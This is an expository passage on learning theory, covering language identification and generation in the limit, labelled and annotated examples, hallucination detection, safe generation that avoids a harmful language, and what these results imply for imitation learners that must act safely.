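Gold studied a version of the game in which the adversary must eventually show every string in the universe, correctly labeled as valid or invalid. He proved that a learner can then identify every countable collection. At step t, the learner guesses the first language among L1 to L_t that agrees with all the labels so far, or any language if none does.

The identifier built from a generator with exact breadth followed the same rule, but it had to infer the labels from what the generator could not output. Here the adversary supplies the labels. L_z is the first copy of K on the list, so each of the finitely many languages before it differs from K on at least one string. The adversary eventually labels that string, and the identifier can then rule the language out.

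Invalid examples can rule out languages that are too large, so the learner doesn't need tell-tales. It needs only membership queries, at most t² at step t.

Once the guess is correct, the learner can use all the unseen strings of the guessed language as its output set. Labelled examples therefore make exact breadth possible for every countable collection, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* points out.

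The adversary can still delay a crucial label for as long as it likes. If the labelled examples are instead drawn independently from a fixed distribution that gives every string a positive probability, the chance of a wrong guess falls exponentially, as it does for generators with a threshold. This is because at most z − 1 particular strings are enough to rule out the languages before L_z.

If every valid string still appears, the learner needs only one invalid example for each earlier language that properly contains K, but that example must be a string in the earlier language. Suppose the universe also includes the negative integers, which no candidate in the missing-number collection contains. Labels marking negative integers as invalid wouldn't help the learner, however many there were, but a single label marking 8 as invalid would be enough to identify K.

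### Questions that the learner chooses

In the standard game, the learner can't ask whether a string belongs to K. Bai and colleagues studied a version in which the learner can ask this about one string of its choice after each example, and the answer is always correct.

A learner that can ask at every step whether a string is in K can identify every countable collection of languages. It asks about u1, u2, u3 and so on, and guesses the first language that agrees with all the examples and answers. The adversary also can't postpone the step by which the learner is right, because the learner decides when to ask about each string. For example, the missing-number list could start with the full set, followed by "all but 1", "all but 2" and so on. If K is "all but 8", the ninth language on the list, the learner is right from step 9 onwards, whatever the order of the examples.

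Letting a learner ask a fixed number of questions, however large, does not expand what it can generate in the limit. Bai and colleagues prove this by showing that a learner that asks no questions can simulate one that does. At every step, the simulating learner reruns the original from the beginning and answers each of its questions about a string with "yes" if the string is already in the sample and "no" otherwise.

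Some of the "no" answers may be wrong at first. If a string that got a "no" later appears as an example, its answer changes to "yes", and the original learner may then ask different questions. But a learner with three questions can receive only 15 sequences of answers, counting those with fewer than three answers, and the simulation never returns to a sequence it has left. The answers therefore eventually stop changing. They must then be correct, because any valid string with the answer "no" would eventually have appeared and changed that answer. From then on, the simulation gives the same outputs as the original learner. The same argument works if the outputs are guesses at K, so a fixed number of questions doesn't help with identification either.

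One label can settle the missing-number game when a thousand questions cannot, because someone who knows K chooses which string to label. That person can point to 8 straight away, but the learner doesn't know where to look, and the missing number may be beyond the last one it asks about.

Unlimited questions also help with some uncountable collections. Without them, no learner can generate from the union of C1, whose sets contain every integer from some point upwards, and C2, whose sets contain every negative integer. A learner that can ask questions can output negative integers while asking whether −1, −2, −3 and so on are in K. If an answer is ever "no", K is not in C2, and the learner switches to ever larger positive integers. Questions don't help with the collection of all infinite sets of positive integers, because the adversary can answer "no" about every number it has not yet shown,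 and then never show that number or any new number the learner outputs.

### Does feedback after pre-training meet the conditions?

Developers pre-train a language model to predict text from a large corpus. They then train it further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of the model's answers. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas suggest in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that this feedback supplies negative examples, and so could reduce hallucinations while limiting the loss of breadth.

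Their theorem supports part of this, since invalid examples carry information that valid ones lack. But it assumes that a correct label eventually arrives for every string, while feedback on a model's answers covers only the strings the model produces. Suppose a generator for the missing-number collection always outputs a number above its largest example. Raters would soon approve every answer, and the generator would never learn whether 8 is valid. To find out, it would have to output 8 and risk an error. Such feedback can correct a generator's mistakes, but it can extend the generator's breadth only if the generator outputs strings that might be invalid.

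Real feedback is also finite. The result of Bai and colleagues suggests that judgements can't make an unidentifiable collection identifiable if their total number has a fixed limit. They can still speed up identification. If the only candidates are the full set and "all but 8", one question about 8 settles which is correct, while a learner without questions might have to wait indefinitely.

Labeling errors can also prevent identification. If K is the full set and a rater wrongly calls 8 invalid, the labels are the same as if K were "all but 8" and every label were correct. So a learner that has to allow for one wrong label can't identify K, even if it sees a label for every number.

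*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) explains that RLHF often uses comparisons instead of labels because people find it easier to compare answers than to give absolute scores. A rater may prefer one of two valid answers or one of two invalid ones, so the preference alone doesn't show whether either is valid.

In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied learning from pairs of strings. Exactly one string in each pair is valid, but the learner isn't told which. Every valid string must appear in some pair. If the candidates are the even numbers and the odd numbers, the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on fit both, so the learner can neither identify K nor generate from it. A single string known to be valid would be enough for both tasks.

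Pairs work well for the "all but n" sets if the full set is excluded. Every pair must contain the missing number, so if the pairs include {3, 8} and {5, 8}, the missing number is 8. Li and colleagues show that a learner can still identify the set despite any finite number of false pairs, by counting how many pairs each number is absent from. The missing number is absent only from false pairs, while the count for every other number keeps growing. With valid examples instead of pairs, a single false example can make these sets impossible to identify. Pairs are therefore less informative than valid examples when the data are clean, but they can be more robust when some of the data are wrong.

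In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues that learning what people reject is a better basis for training than learning what they prefer. Cheng's reason is that prohibitions are finite and can be checked separately, so they can converge to a stable boundary. The missing-number collection fits this description because K has at most one invalid string. But invalid examples have no general advantage in Gold's setting. Suppose the universe is all the integers except 0, and K consists of all the negative integers and at most one positive integer. The invalid strings are then all the positive integers, or all but one. A learner that sees only invalid strings faces the missing-number problem again and can't identify K. A learner that sees valid strings can identify K by guessing only the negative integers until a positive integer appears, then adding it to the guess.

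### Annotated valid examples

Annotating valid strings, like labelling invalid ones, can get around Gold's impossibility result. In *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026) proved that valid examples with suitable annotations are enough to make every countable collection identifiable in the limit. Their motivating examples were comments in source code and step-by-step arguments in mathematical texts, which make such material easier to learn from.

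In this model, an annotation assigns a colour to each beginning of a string: the empty string, the first letter, the first two letters and so on. Every candidate language has its own rule for choosing the colours, and the learner knows all the rules. For an alphabet of k letters, k + 1 colours are enough to ensure that whenever one candidate properly contains another, some string in the smaller one has different colours under the two rules. If the learner guesses a language that properly contains the true one, the adversary must therefore eventually show a valid string whose colours don't match the guessed language's rule.

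A very simple annotation is enough to make the missing-number collection identifiable: color every example red if K is the full set and blue if K is missing a number. A learner that sees a red example can identify K immediately. If the example is blue, only the "all but n" sets remain, and the learner can identify K among them without further help.

The colours depend on K, so whoever adds them must know something about K that the uncoloured examples do not show. Comments and worked steps can help in practice even when they do not distinguish the candidates in the way the theorem requires, but the theorem does not cover those cases.

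### Detecting another generator's errors

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether a learner can tell if another generator makes errors. In their game, the adversary chooses K, an enumeration of K, and the set G of strings the other generator can produce. G doesn't have to be one of the candidate languages. At each step the learner, called the detector, sees a valid example, asks whether particular strings belong to G, and declares whether G lies entirely inside K. It succeeds if its verdict is correct from some step on.

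In the missing-number game, suppose G is the set of all positive integers. The generator makes no errors if K is the full set, but it can make one if K lacks a number. As against an identifier, the adversary can withhold one number at a time until the detector reports that G contains an error. The detector must eventually do so, because K could lack that number. In the end K is the full set, and the detector has falsely reported an error infinitely often.

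Karbasi and colleagues proved that a countable collection allows detection from valid examples exactly when a learner can identify it. If an identifier exists, the detector checks at step t whether any of the strings u1 to u_t is in G but not in the identifier's current guess. Once the guess is right, the detector will eventually find an error if there is one, because it checks one more string at each step.

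For the converse, the identifier uses the detector to test candidate languages. At step t, it runs the detector with G set to each language among L1 to L_t that contains the whole sample, and guesses the first one the detector accepts. A language before K that lacks a string of K eventually fails to contain the sample. A language that properly contains K eventually fails the detector's test because it contains invalid strings. K eventually passes, so the identifier settles on it.

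In one illustration, Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly state that no detector exists when the candidate languages are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The smallest member of each language is the number that generates it, so a learner can identify K by guessing the multiples of the smallest example seen so far. By the theorem, a detector therefore exists. The error does not affect the proofs.

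The theorem means that a learner may be able to produce valid strings without being able to tell whether another generator does. In the missing-number game, a generator can choose numbers the adversary won't interfere with, whereas a detector must judge every string in G, including any the adversary is still withholding.

This difficulty arises only when G is infinite. If the detector receives a finite list of outputs, it can report an error until every string on the list has appeared among the examples. Its answer will eventually be correct, although it may report an error in a valid list for a very long time.

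Detection is simple with labelled examples. The detector declares an error once it sees a string labelled "invalid" that belongs to G, and declares no error until then. If G lies inside K, this never happens. Otherwise G contains an invalid string, and the adversary must eventually show it with its label. Karbasi and colleagues state the result for countable collections, but the method uses neither the list of candidates nor the valid examples, so it also works for uncountable collections.

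"(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models" concludes that negative examples are essential for detection and that this helps explain the value of RLHF. The first conclusion is too strong, because suitable annotations on valid examples would also make every countable collection of languages identifiable, and therefore allow detection. The method also depends on correct labels. If a rater wrongly marks one string in G, the set of strings the generator can produce, as invalid, the detector will report an error forever. Even with correct labels, only a report of error is final, because the next label could always reveal an invalid string in G.

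## Can a learner avoid harmful strings that overlap with valid ones?

Some valid outputs are ones a system should never produce, such as a correct recipe for a poison in answer to a chemistry question. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a second unknown language, the harmful language H, to the game. The learner must not output strings of H, even those that are also in K.

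### The game with a harmful language

The adversary picks K from one countable list of infinite languages and H from another. The learner knows both lists and can check whether a string belongs to any given language on either list. At each step the adversary shows one string, labelled "valid" if it comes from K and "harmful" if it comes from H. Every string of K must eventually appear as valid, and every string of H as harmful. A string in both languages therefore appears with both labels, but the adversary decides which label comes first and how long the other takes to appear.

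From some step on, the learner must output only new strings from K \ H, the strings of K that are not in H. If K \ H is finite or empty, the learner would run out of such strings, so from some step on it must instead output a special symbol, ⊥, meaning that nothing safe is left. Anastasopoulos and colleagues included this requirement because they consider it unacceptable to output an unsafe string when no safe one exists.

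A string labeled "valid" can also be harmful. Suppose K is the set of positive integers and H is the set of multiples of 10. The adversary can label 10 as valid at the first step and wait until step one million to label it as harmful. The learner can tell from a "harmful" label that a string is in H, but no label lets it conclude that a string is outside H.

This breaks Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm if the learner treats K \ H as the target and the valid strings as its examples. Their proof relies on the target always being consistent with the examples. Here the target is the set of numbers that don't end in 0, which is inconsistent with the first example, 10. The learner could readmit this language once 10 turns out to be harmful, but by then the adversary may have shown 20 as valid. The adversary can always have some string that it has shown as valid but not yet as harmful, so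 the target may never be consistent. The learner therefore has to keep the two lists apart, testing candidates for K against the valid strings and candidates for H against the harmful ones.

### Identifying the safe language

A learner can't always identify K \ H, even if this language is on its list. In Anastasopoulos and colleagues' proof, K is the set of all integers. H contains 0, the positive even numbers, and either no negative integers, those from −1 down to some −a, or all the negative integers.

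The adversary starts as if no negative integer were harmful. Once the learner guesses that they are all safe, as it eventually must, the adversary shows −1 as harmful. Once the learner guesses that everything below −1 is safe, the adversary shows −2 as harmful, and so on. In the end, all the negative integers are harmful and only the positive odd numbers are safe, but the learner has guessed a language larger than this infinitely often.

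In the example from Anastasopoulos and colleagues, K contains every integer, so every integer eventually appears as valid, whether it is safe or not. The "valid" labels therefore carry no information, and the learner has to work out H from examples of H alone, which is Gold's original problem. By contrast, a learner that sees every string correctly labelled as valid or invalid can identify every countable collection. Anastasopoulos and colleagues attribute the difference between the two settings to strings in neither K nor H, which never get a "harmful" label, but their example has no such strings.

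Safe generation is easy in this example. Every candidate for K in the proof contains the positive odd numbers and no candidate for H contains any of them, so the learner can keep outputting new positive odd numbers.

### Comparing candidates with a safe generator

Anastasopoulos and colleagues also set out to prove that safe generation is at least as hard as identification. They assume that a safe generator exists for all collections and use it to build an identifier.

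To compare two candidates M and N, the identifier sets up an artificial game in which M is the target and N is the harmful language. It gives the generator t strings from the two languages and checks whether the output is in M but not in N. If so, M is not a subset of N. Otherwise, the identifier assumes that it is. It then swaps the languages and repeats the test. At step t, it uses these results to sort the consistent languages among L1 to L_t, placing smaller languages before larger ones that contain them, and guesses the first. Languages that properly contain K, the usual obstacle to identification, should end up behind K, and new examples should rule out the languages in front of it.

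The test fails when the difference between two languages is finite but not empty. For example, removing "all but 8" from the full set of positive integers leaves only the number 8, so a correct safe generator eventually outputs ⊥, and the identifier wrongly concludes that the full set is a subset of "all but 8". Anastasopoulos and colleagues set finite differences aside, but one could avoid them by replacing each string with infinitely many copies.

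A more serious gap is that the proof assumes there is a step after which the safe generator is right about every pair of candidates. Such a step exists for any single pair and enumeration, but it can vary with both, as the formal definition in Li and Zhang's library makes explicit. With infinitely many pairs, these steps may have no maximum. The identifier first considers L_t at step t, using only t strings per comparison, so it may keep reaching new languages for which t strings are too few.

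The same problem affects the languages in front of K. Each of them lacks some string of K, so an example eventually rules it out. But new languages are continually added to the list, and there may be no step after which no languages remain in front of K.

Even a perfect test for subset relations between the candidates would not close this second gap, because no learner can identify the missing-number collection, however much it computes. The gap is easy to close for finite collections, but a learner can identify those anyway.

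### Why the learner can't tell that nothing is safe

Safe generation is still at least as hard as identification. A direct proof replaces each positive integer with an infinite row of copies, so the missing-number collection becomes the full grid and every grid that lacks exactly one row. K is the full grid, which the learner knows, and H may be any grid in the collection. If H lacks row 8, the strings in row 8 are safe and all others are harmful. If H is the full grid, no string is safe.

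The adversary starts by showing harmful strings from every row except row 1. If it did this forever, row 1 would be safe, so the learner must eventually output a string from it. The adversary then shows a string in row 1 as harmful and picks another row from which it has not yet shown any harmful string. It shows no harmful strings from that row until the learner outputs a string from it, then repeats the process with a new row. At the start of each round, it also shows the first string of the grid that it has not yet shown as harmful. After infinitely many rounds it has shown every string as harmful, so H is the full grid and the learner should have settled on ⊥, but the learner has output a string at the end of every round.

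The same argument works for any collection that a learner can't identify. Such a collection contains a language L without a tell-tale, so any finite sample from L also fits a candidate that is a proper subset of L. Let K consist of all copies of the strings in L. However many harmful strings the adversary has shown, H may still be the copies of a smaller candidate. The learner must then start outputting copies of the strings that candidate lacks, and the adversary can later show those as harmful too. A learner can therefore safely generate for every K and H from the copied collection only if the original collection is identifiable.

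Anastasopoulos and colleagues have a similar argument that does not depend on their reduction. They give the learner an oracle that always correctly answers whether one infinite set minus another is empty. The two lists must include a K and an H with K ⊆ H. Any finite samples from K and H must also fit smaller candidates K′ and H′ for which K′ \ H′ is infinite. The adversary enumerates K′ and H′ until the learner outputs a string in K′ \ H′. It then shows the strings it has skipped and moves on to another pair of smaller candidates. The true languages turn out to be K and H, so no string is safe, but the learner has output a string for every pair.

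The grids meet this condition if K and H are each allowed to lack a row. Whatever the adversary has shown, K could lack one row that has not yet appeared and H could lack another, which leaves a whole row of safe strings. The learner can use the oracle to find out which pairs of candidates have an empty difference, but not which pair the adversary has chosen. This proof does not have the reduction's gap, so it shows on its own that safe generation is impossible for some countable collections.

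### When the learner can identify both languages

If both lists are identifiable, the learner eventually knows K and H, but may still be unable to tell whether K \ H is infinite. Anastasopoulos and colleagues argue this from the halting problem. For a given computer program, they let K be the natural numbers and H be either K or K without 0, depending on whether the program halts. Deciding whether K \ H is empty would then solve the halting problem.

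This proves that no algorithm can decide emptiness, but a safe generator doesn't have to decide it in this example. K \ H is either empty or {0}, and ⊥ is the correct output in both cases. The learner instead has to determine whether K \ H is finite or infinite.

Their conclusion is nevertheless right for a learner that has to work for all collections using only membership queries. One candidate for each language is enough to defeat it. Let K be the positive integers, and let the adversary construct H while the learner is running. Whenever the learner asks whether a number is in H, the adversary answers "yes", unless it has already excluded that number. It also keeps showing numbers as harmful. If it did this forever, K \ H would be finite, so the learner must output ⊥ at some step. The adversary then excludes from H one large number that it has not shown as harmful and that the learner has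 not asked about, and continues as before. After infinitely many rounds, K \ H is infinite, but the learner has output ⊥ infinitely often. (It could avoid this by asking questions forever at some step, but then it would never produce another output.)

Anastasopoulos and colleagues note that identifiability and the oracle are enough together. Once the learner has identified K and H, it can ask the oracle at each step whether every string in K is in H or in the sample. If K \ H is finite, all its strings eventually appear in the sample, and from then on the answer is "yes" and the learner outputs ⊥. If K \ H is infinite, the answer is always "no", and the learner can search until it finds a new safe string.

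If both lists are finite, a designer can build in a table of which differences are infinite. A learner can therefore handle every finite part of the grid collection, but not the whole collection. The same can happen when the learner is given pairs of strings and isn't told which string is valid. In that setting, Li and colleagues found a countable collection from which no learner can generate, although generation is possible for each of its finite parts.

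### When every difference is infinite

Anastasopoulos and colleagues found that safe generation is always possible if every candidate for K still has infinitely many strings after any one candidate for H is removed from it. The learner then never needs ⊥, and neither list has to be identifiable.

The learner can use a small candidate for K and a large candidate for H. For K, it uses the language C from Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm, which is the critical language with the highest index among the first t. From some step on, C lies inside K. For H, the learner uses B, the first candidate on the list that contains all the harmful strings shown so far. It then outputs the first new string in C \ B.

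This works for much the same reason that K eventually becomes critical. The adversary must eventually rule out every candidate listed before H that lacks a string of H. So from some step on, B is the first language on the list that contains all of H, which may be H itself or a larger language. From then on, every string in C \ B is in K and not in H. C \ B is infinite by assumption, so the learner always finds a new string.

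Trying the candidates for K in order fails because the learner can get stuck at a language that is too large and output invalid strings forever. The learner can get stuck in the same way on the harmful list, but if B is too large, it only avoids more strings than it needs to. Using a critical language for H instead would be a mistake, because that language may be too small, and the learner could then output harmful strings forever.

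Suppose K comes from the missing-number collection, and the candidates for H are the even numbers, the multiples of 3 and the multiples of 4, in that order. If H is the multiples of 4, every harmful string is even, so the learner always uses the even numbers as B. It therefore outputs only odd numbers, even though 2, 6 and 10 may be safe. If H is the multiples of 3 and the first harmful strings are 6, 12 and 18, the learner again starts with the even numbers and may output 3, which is harmful. Once the adversary shows an odd multiple of 3 as harmful, the learner switches to the multiples of 3 and outputs no more harmful strings.

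The learner can carry out this method using only membership queries. At each step, it needs finitely many queries to check which candidates for H contain the harmful strings. For K, it uses the search on finite prefixes from Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm but skips every string in B. The search still ends because every candidate for K contains infinitely many strings outside B.

### When K and H share only finitely many strings

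Anastasopoulos and colleagues also mention the case where K and H have only finitely many strings in common. The learner can then ignore the harmful examples and use any method that generates from K in the limit. The shared strings are all in K, so they eventually appear as valid examples. After that, the learner can't output them because its outputs must be new, so every later output in K is outside H.

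For example, if K is the positive integers and H consists of 5, 8 and all the negative integers, the learner is safe once the adversary has shown 5 and 8 and the learner produces only new positive integers. Only the true K and H need a small overlap. Other pairs on the lists may overlap in any way, because the learner never uses the harmful list.

### Harm without the ⊥ requirement

In the grid example where K is the full grid, the ⊥ requirement causes all the difficulty. Anastasopoulos and colleagues define a relaxed version of the game, in which the learner may output anything if K \ H is finite. The learner can then output a new string from the first row in which it has seen no harmful string. If H lacks row 8, each of the first seven rows eventually gets a harmful string, and the learner stays with row 8 from then on. If H is the full grid, K \ H is empty, so any output is allowed. The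 same strategy fails in the original game because the learner never settles on ⊥.

The single-pair example from the halting problem discussion is also easy without this requirement. A learner given K, H and a guarantee that K \ H is infinite only has to search for the next safe string.

But dropping the ⊥ requirement does not make safe generation possible for every collection. Some collections defeat every learner even if the true K and H always have an infinite difference. Suppose these are the candidates:

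- K is either the set of all positive integers or, for some j, the even numbers together with 1 to j.
- H is either the set of all even numbers or, for some j, the multiples of 4 together with the even numbers up to j.

The adversary starts as if j were 10 for both languages. The safe strings would then be 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 14, 18, 22 and so on. The five odd numbers eventually appear as examples, so the learner must at some point output a new even number, such as 22. The adversary then switches to a much larger j, which fits everything it has shown so far, and waits for the learner to output another new even number. At the start of each round, it also shows the smallest positive integer not yet shown as valid and the smallest even number not yet shown as harmful.

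After infinitely many rounds, K is the set of all positive integers and H is the set of all even numbers. The odd numbers are safe, so the learner never needed to output ⊥. But in every round it output an even number, which is harmful.

The method for infinite differences fails here because a small candidate for K and a large one for H may leave too few strings. If the learner takes the even numbers plus 1 through 10 as K and all the even numbers as H, only 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 remain. A larger K would add odd numbers and a smaller H would add even numbers, but the learner can't tell which to choose.

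This kind of failure requires both languages to be hard to identify. Suppose a learner can identify K, is guaranteed that the true K \ H is infinite, and can determine which pairs of candidates have an infinite difference. It can then discard every candidate for H that contains all but finitely many strings of K. H stays on the list, so the first consistent candidate that remains eventually contains all of H and still leaves infinitely many safe strings. If the learner can identify H instead, it can discard every candidate for K that has only finitely many strings outside H, and use the critical languages among the rest.

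## What follows for imitators that must behave safely?

An imitator is a system that learns how to act from demonstrations. The generation game describes an imitator if we treat strings as behaviours, K as the set of acceptable behaviours, and examples as demonstrations. By Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem, an imitator with a countable list of candidates for K can reach a point after which every new thing it does is acceptable, without having to learn exactly which behaviours are acceptable.

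The missing-number collection then describes a world in which every act is allowed except, perhaps, one unknown act. An imitator that always chooses the act numbered one above the highest it has seen eventually avoids the forbidden act without finding out which one it is. This works only because the imitator chooses its own acts, so the guarantee does not hold when a user asks for act 8.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the candidates, the demonstrations and the cost of mistakes, and a real imitator may not satisfy them.

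### When the true set is not a candidate

Suppose a designer lists only the missing-number candidates, but acts 8 and 20 are both forbidden. Demonstrations eventually cover 1 to 7 and 9 to 19. From then on, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm uses "all but 8" and chooses the smallest undemonstrated act in that set, which is 20. Nobody ever demonstrates 20, so the imitator commits this forbidden act at every later step.

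The designer could add every set that lacks only finitely many acts, and the list would still be countable. But the designer can't include every rule that a computer program can check, because no single program can answer membership queries for a list of all such rules. If one could, another program could allow every odd-numbered act, and allow act 2n exactly when the n-th rule forbids it. Its rule would differ from every rule on the list. So the designer must choose a narrower family, such as the rules that programs can check within a fixed amount of memory, and hope that it contains the true rule.

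Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, studied what happens when no candidate is exactly right. In their model, the learner answers a series of questions and sees one correct answer to each, but isn't told whether its own answer was correct. They proved that even with only three candidates, the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best candidate can grow in proportion to the number of questions.

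*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapted the argument to randomly drawn examples. Suppose an imitator repeatedly faces the same situation and can choose act 1, 2 or 3. Each candidate rule allows two acts: 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. In fact, two times out of three, 1 and 2 are both acceptable and the demonstrator picks one of them at random. The rest of the time, only 3 is acceptable.

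Each act then makes up a third of the demonstrations. The demonstrations would look the same if 1 or 2 were the odd one out, so the imitator can't tell which act to avoid. The best candidate is wrong a third of the time, but in at least one of the three cases the imitator chooses an unacceptable act at least four times out of nine, however many demonstrations it sees. If the imitator also learns after each choice whether it was acceptable, Pour and colleagues show that its extra mistakes need only grow roughly with the square root of the number of choices.

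### Faulty and incomplete demonstrations

The game also assumes that every demonstration is acceptable and that demonstrators eventually show all of K. Earlier results showed that a learner can succeed without seeing all of K if the collection is countable, and that it can tolerate errors if they become rare enough. But people who share a bad habit, such as driving slightly too fast, produce a steady share of unacceptable demonstrations, and for some finite collections no learner can succeed under those conditions.

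A demonstration can also be both correct and harmful. The imitator then needs examples of harm as well, and Anastasopoulos and colleagues showed that even these are not always enough.

### Mistakes and the decision to deploy

An imitator that succeeds in the limit may behave badly many times first, and the bounds on the number of mistakes help only if the people affected can survive that many.

Someone also has to decide when the imitator may act without supervision. In the missing-number collection, demonstrations alone never justify removing supervision, because they can't show whether the imitator has made its last mistake. Developers often stop training a system before they deploy it, but an imitator that stops learning loses its guarantee, because no learner can always settle on one infinite set of valid outputs for this collection.

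Outside knowledge can solve the problem. If the designer knows that any forbidden act is among the first 1,000, the imitator can safely use any later act, even before seeing a demonstration.

### Safe but useless behaviour

An imitator can pass the test without doing anything useful. Suppose that waiting is always acceptable and that waits of different lengths count as different behaviours. An imitator that waits a little longer each time always does something new and acceptable, so it would pass even if the demonstrators were surgeons and it never treated a patient.

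Requiring the imitator to cover a large share of K doesn't guarantee that it will be useful. If only every thousandth behaviour on the list treats a patient and the rest are forms of waiting, an imitator that covers every form of waiting but never treats anyone has a density of 99.9%. A designer can put useful behaviours first in the ordering, but density depends only on the long run, so an imitator could skip the first million behaviours without lowering its density. Usefulness has to be a separate requirement. One way to impose it is to let someone else choose the situation in which the imitator must act.

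### Acting in a given situation

It makes sense to require new behaviour from an imitator because an act that was safe when demonstrated may be dangerous in another situation. If each string describes both a situation and what the imitator does in it, the same act in a new situation is a new string.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan model this with prompts. At each step, the adversary gives the learner a string of K and a prompt, which is the beginning of a string. The learner must output a new string of K that starts with the prompt. For an imitator, the prompt describes the situation and the rest of the string is its response.

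"Language Generation in the Limit" calls a prompt *robust* if every candidate language contains arbitrarily long continuations of it. With robust prompts, a learner can succeed in the limit for every countable collection of languages. It uses the same search as before but continues until it finds a string that starts with the prompt. From some step on, the part of the language it has searched lies inside the target language K, so the continuation is valid. This works even if no example has started with that prompt.

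Robustness is a strong requirement for an imitator, because every candidate rule must allow infinitely many responses to the situation. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also consider prompts that have at least one new continuation in K but may have none in other candidates. The language the learner would normally use may then be too small to contain a response, so the learner goes back along the chain of critical languages to the last one that has a new continuation. It never has to go back past K, because K always has one.

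To complete a prompt, the learner must determine whether an infinite language contains any new string that starts with the prompt, which membership queries can't always settle. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore also let it query whether a candidate language is a subset of a given regular language. An ordinary program can decide this for context-free languages, so the learner needs no extra help with those. They left open what learners can do in general with such prompts.

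Even with these guarantees, an imitator may need to wait for a demonstration in the right situation. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example, there are two candidate languages over the letters a and b:

- L1 contains all strings that start with a, and the strings of odd length that start with b.
- L2 contains all strings that start with a, and the strings of even length that start with b.

Without prompts, the learner can output strings that start with a and be right from the first step. With prompts, the adversary can show a million strings that start with a and then give the prompt b. A response of odd length is wrong if K is L2, and one of even length is wrong if K is L1. No fixed number of examples rules out this error, even though there are only two candidates.

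The learner still succeeds in the limit, because the adversary must eventually show a string that starts with b, and its length resolves the ambiguity. A real imitator may have to act before it sees such a demonstration. If strings that start with a describe driving on dry roads and strings that start with b describe driving on ice, the imitator could see any number of demonstrations on dry roads and still be unprepared for ice.

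Whether demonstrations carry over to new situations depends on the designer's list of candidates. If L1 contained only strings of odd length and L2 only strings of even length, whatever their first letter, the learner could infer how to respond to b from a single string starting with a. But if the list links situations in the wrong way, the imitator will confidently do the wrong thing in situations that nobody has demonstrated.

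### Learning safety constraints from demonstrations

Researchers built imitators that avoid the unknown parts of the safe set before the theory of generation in the limit existed. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies demonstrators who pursue different goals but obey the same safety constraints. For instance, some drivers may want to turn left and others right, while all keep their distance from other cars. The learner knows neither the goals nor the constraints.

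A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Lindner and colleagues describe each policy by its average long-run totals for known features, such as speed and crashes. They assume that every safety cost is a weighted sum of these totals, and that a policy is safe if each cost stays below a limit. The learner doesn't know the weights or the limits.

Suppose one safe policy has totals of 2 and 6 for two features, and another has totals of 6 and 2. A policy with totals of 4 and 4 must also be safe, because each of its costs is halfway between those of the other two. In general, every policy whose totals lie in the convex hull of the demonstrated totals is safe. The learner can then search these policies for the one that best serves a new goal.

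This is closure in a different setting, because a policy in the hull is safe under every set of constraints that fits the demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues also prove that the hull is the largest set with this guarantee, since any policy outside it breaks some possible set of constraints that all the demonstrators obey. Their learner therefore needs no period of trial and error, unlike Kleinberg and Mullainathan's, but the guarantee depends on the assumptions about the features and the demonstrators. An unsafe demonstration could add unsafe policies to the hull. The constraints also limit only average costs, so a policy that meets them can still exceed the limits on a particular occasion.

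The experiments used simulated 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. Over 100 random seeds, the method consistently found safe policies and approached the best safe performance as the number of demonstrations grew. The comparison methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, produced unsafe policies.

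This failure occurs because reward alone can't rule out the unsafe choice. Suppose the best safe policy enters a restricted cell half the time, which is as often as the constraint allows. If a reward function makes this mixture optimal, entering the cell every time must also be optimal, since otherwise the agent could do better by never entering it.

Lindner and colleagues also tested a simple imitator that stored all the demonstrated policies and chose the best one for the new goal. In the grids it did as well as their own method, even when the goals changed. But it became unsafe when they trained it in a grid where the agent sometimes moved at random and tested it in one without random moves, because the same policy can have different consequences in a different environment.

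The second test was a driving simulation at a four-way intersection, run with five random seeds. With about 200 demonstrations, the method found policies that were both safe and effective. It could also learn the constraints from left and right turns and then drive straight ahead safely. When the hull was small, the program that searched for a policy sometimes failed to find one within it. A default controller then stopped the car before the intersection, which was safe but earned a return of zero.

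### Learning to give a correct answer

More recent work drops the geometric assumptions. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) consider questions that may have many correct answers, such as requests for a proof or a program. The learner sees one correct answer to each training question and must then answer new questions, where any correct answer is acceptable. It is given a finite list of candidate rules for what counts as correct, but no information about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers.

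Kleinberg and colleagues later showed that language generation fits this framework. The question at each step is to name a string of K that has not yet appeared, and the adversary's next example is a demonstrated answer.

Joshi and colleagues argue that this describes supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model on prompts paired with good responses. Developers usually adjust the model to make those responses as likely as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. Joshi and colleagues prove that this method can fail even with two candidate rules.

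In their first example, every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under one rule only 0 is correct, and under the other both are. If the first rule is true, the demonstrator always answers 0, which fits both rules. A maximum-likelihood learner may then adopt the second rule and answer 1 to every new question. This is the familiar problem of a guess that is too large. A learner that looked for an answer that both rules allow would choose 0 and never be wrong.

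This can happen even if we try to prevent it by assuming that the demonstrator picks evenly among all correct answers, which favors rules that accept fewer answers. Suppose the true rule accepts 101 answers, a false rule accepts 100, and the only answer they share is the one the demonstrator always gives. That answer is slightly more likely under the false rule, so the learner adopts the false rule however many demonstrations it sees. It then picks evenly among that rule's 100 answers and is right 1% of the time, whereas copying the demonstrator would have made it right every time.

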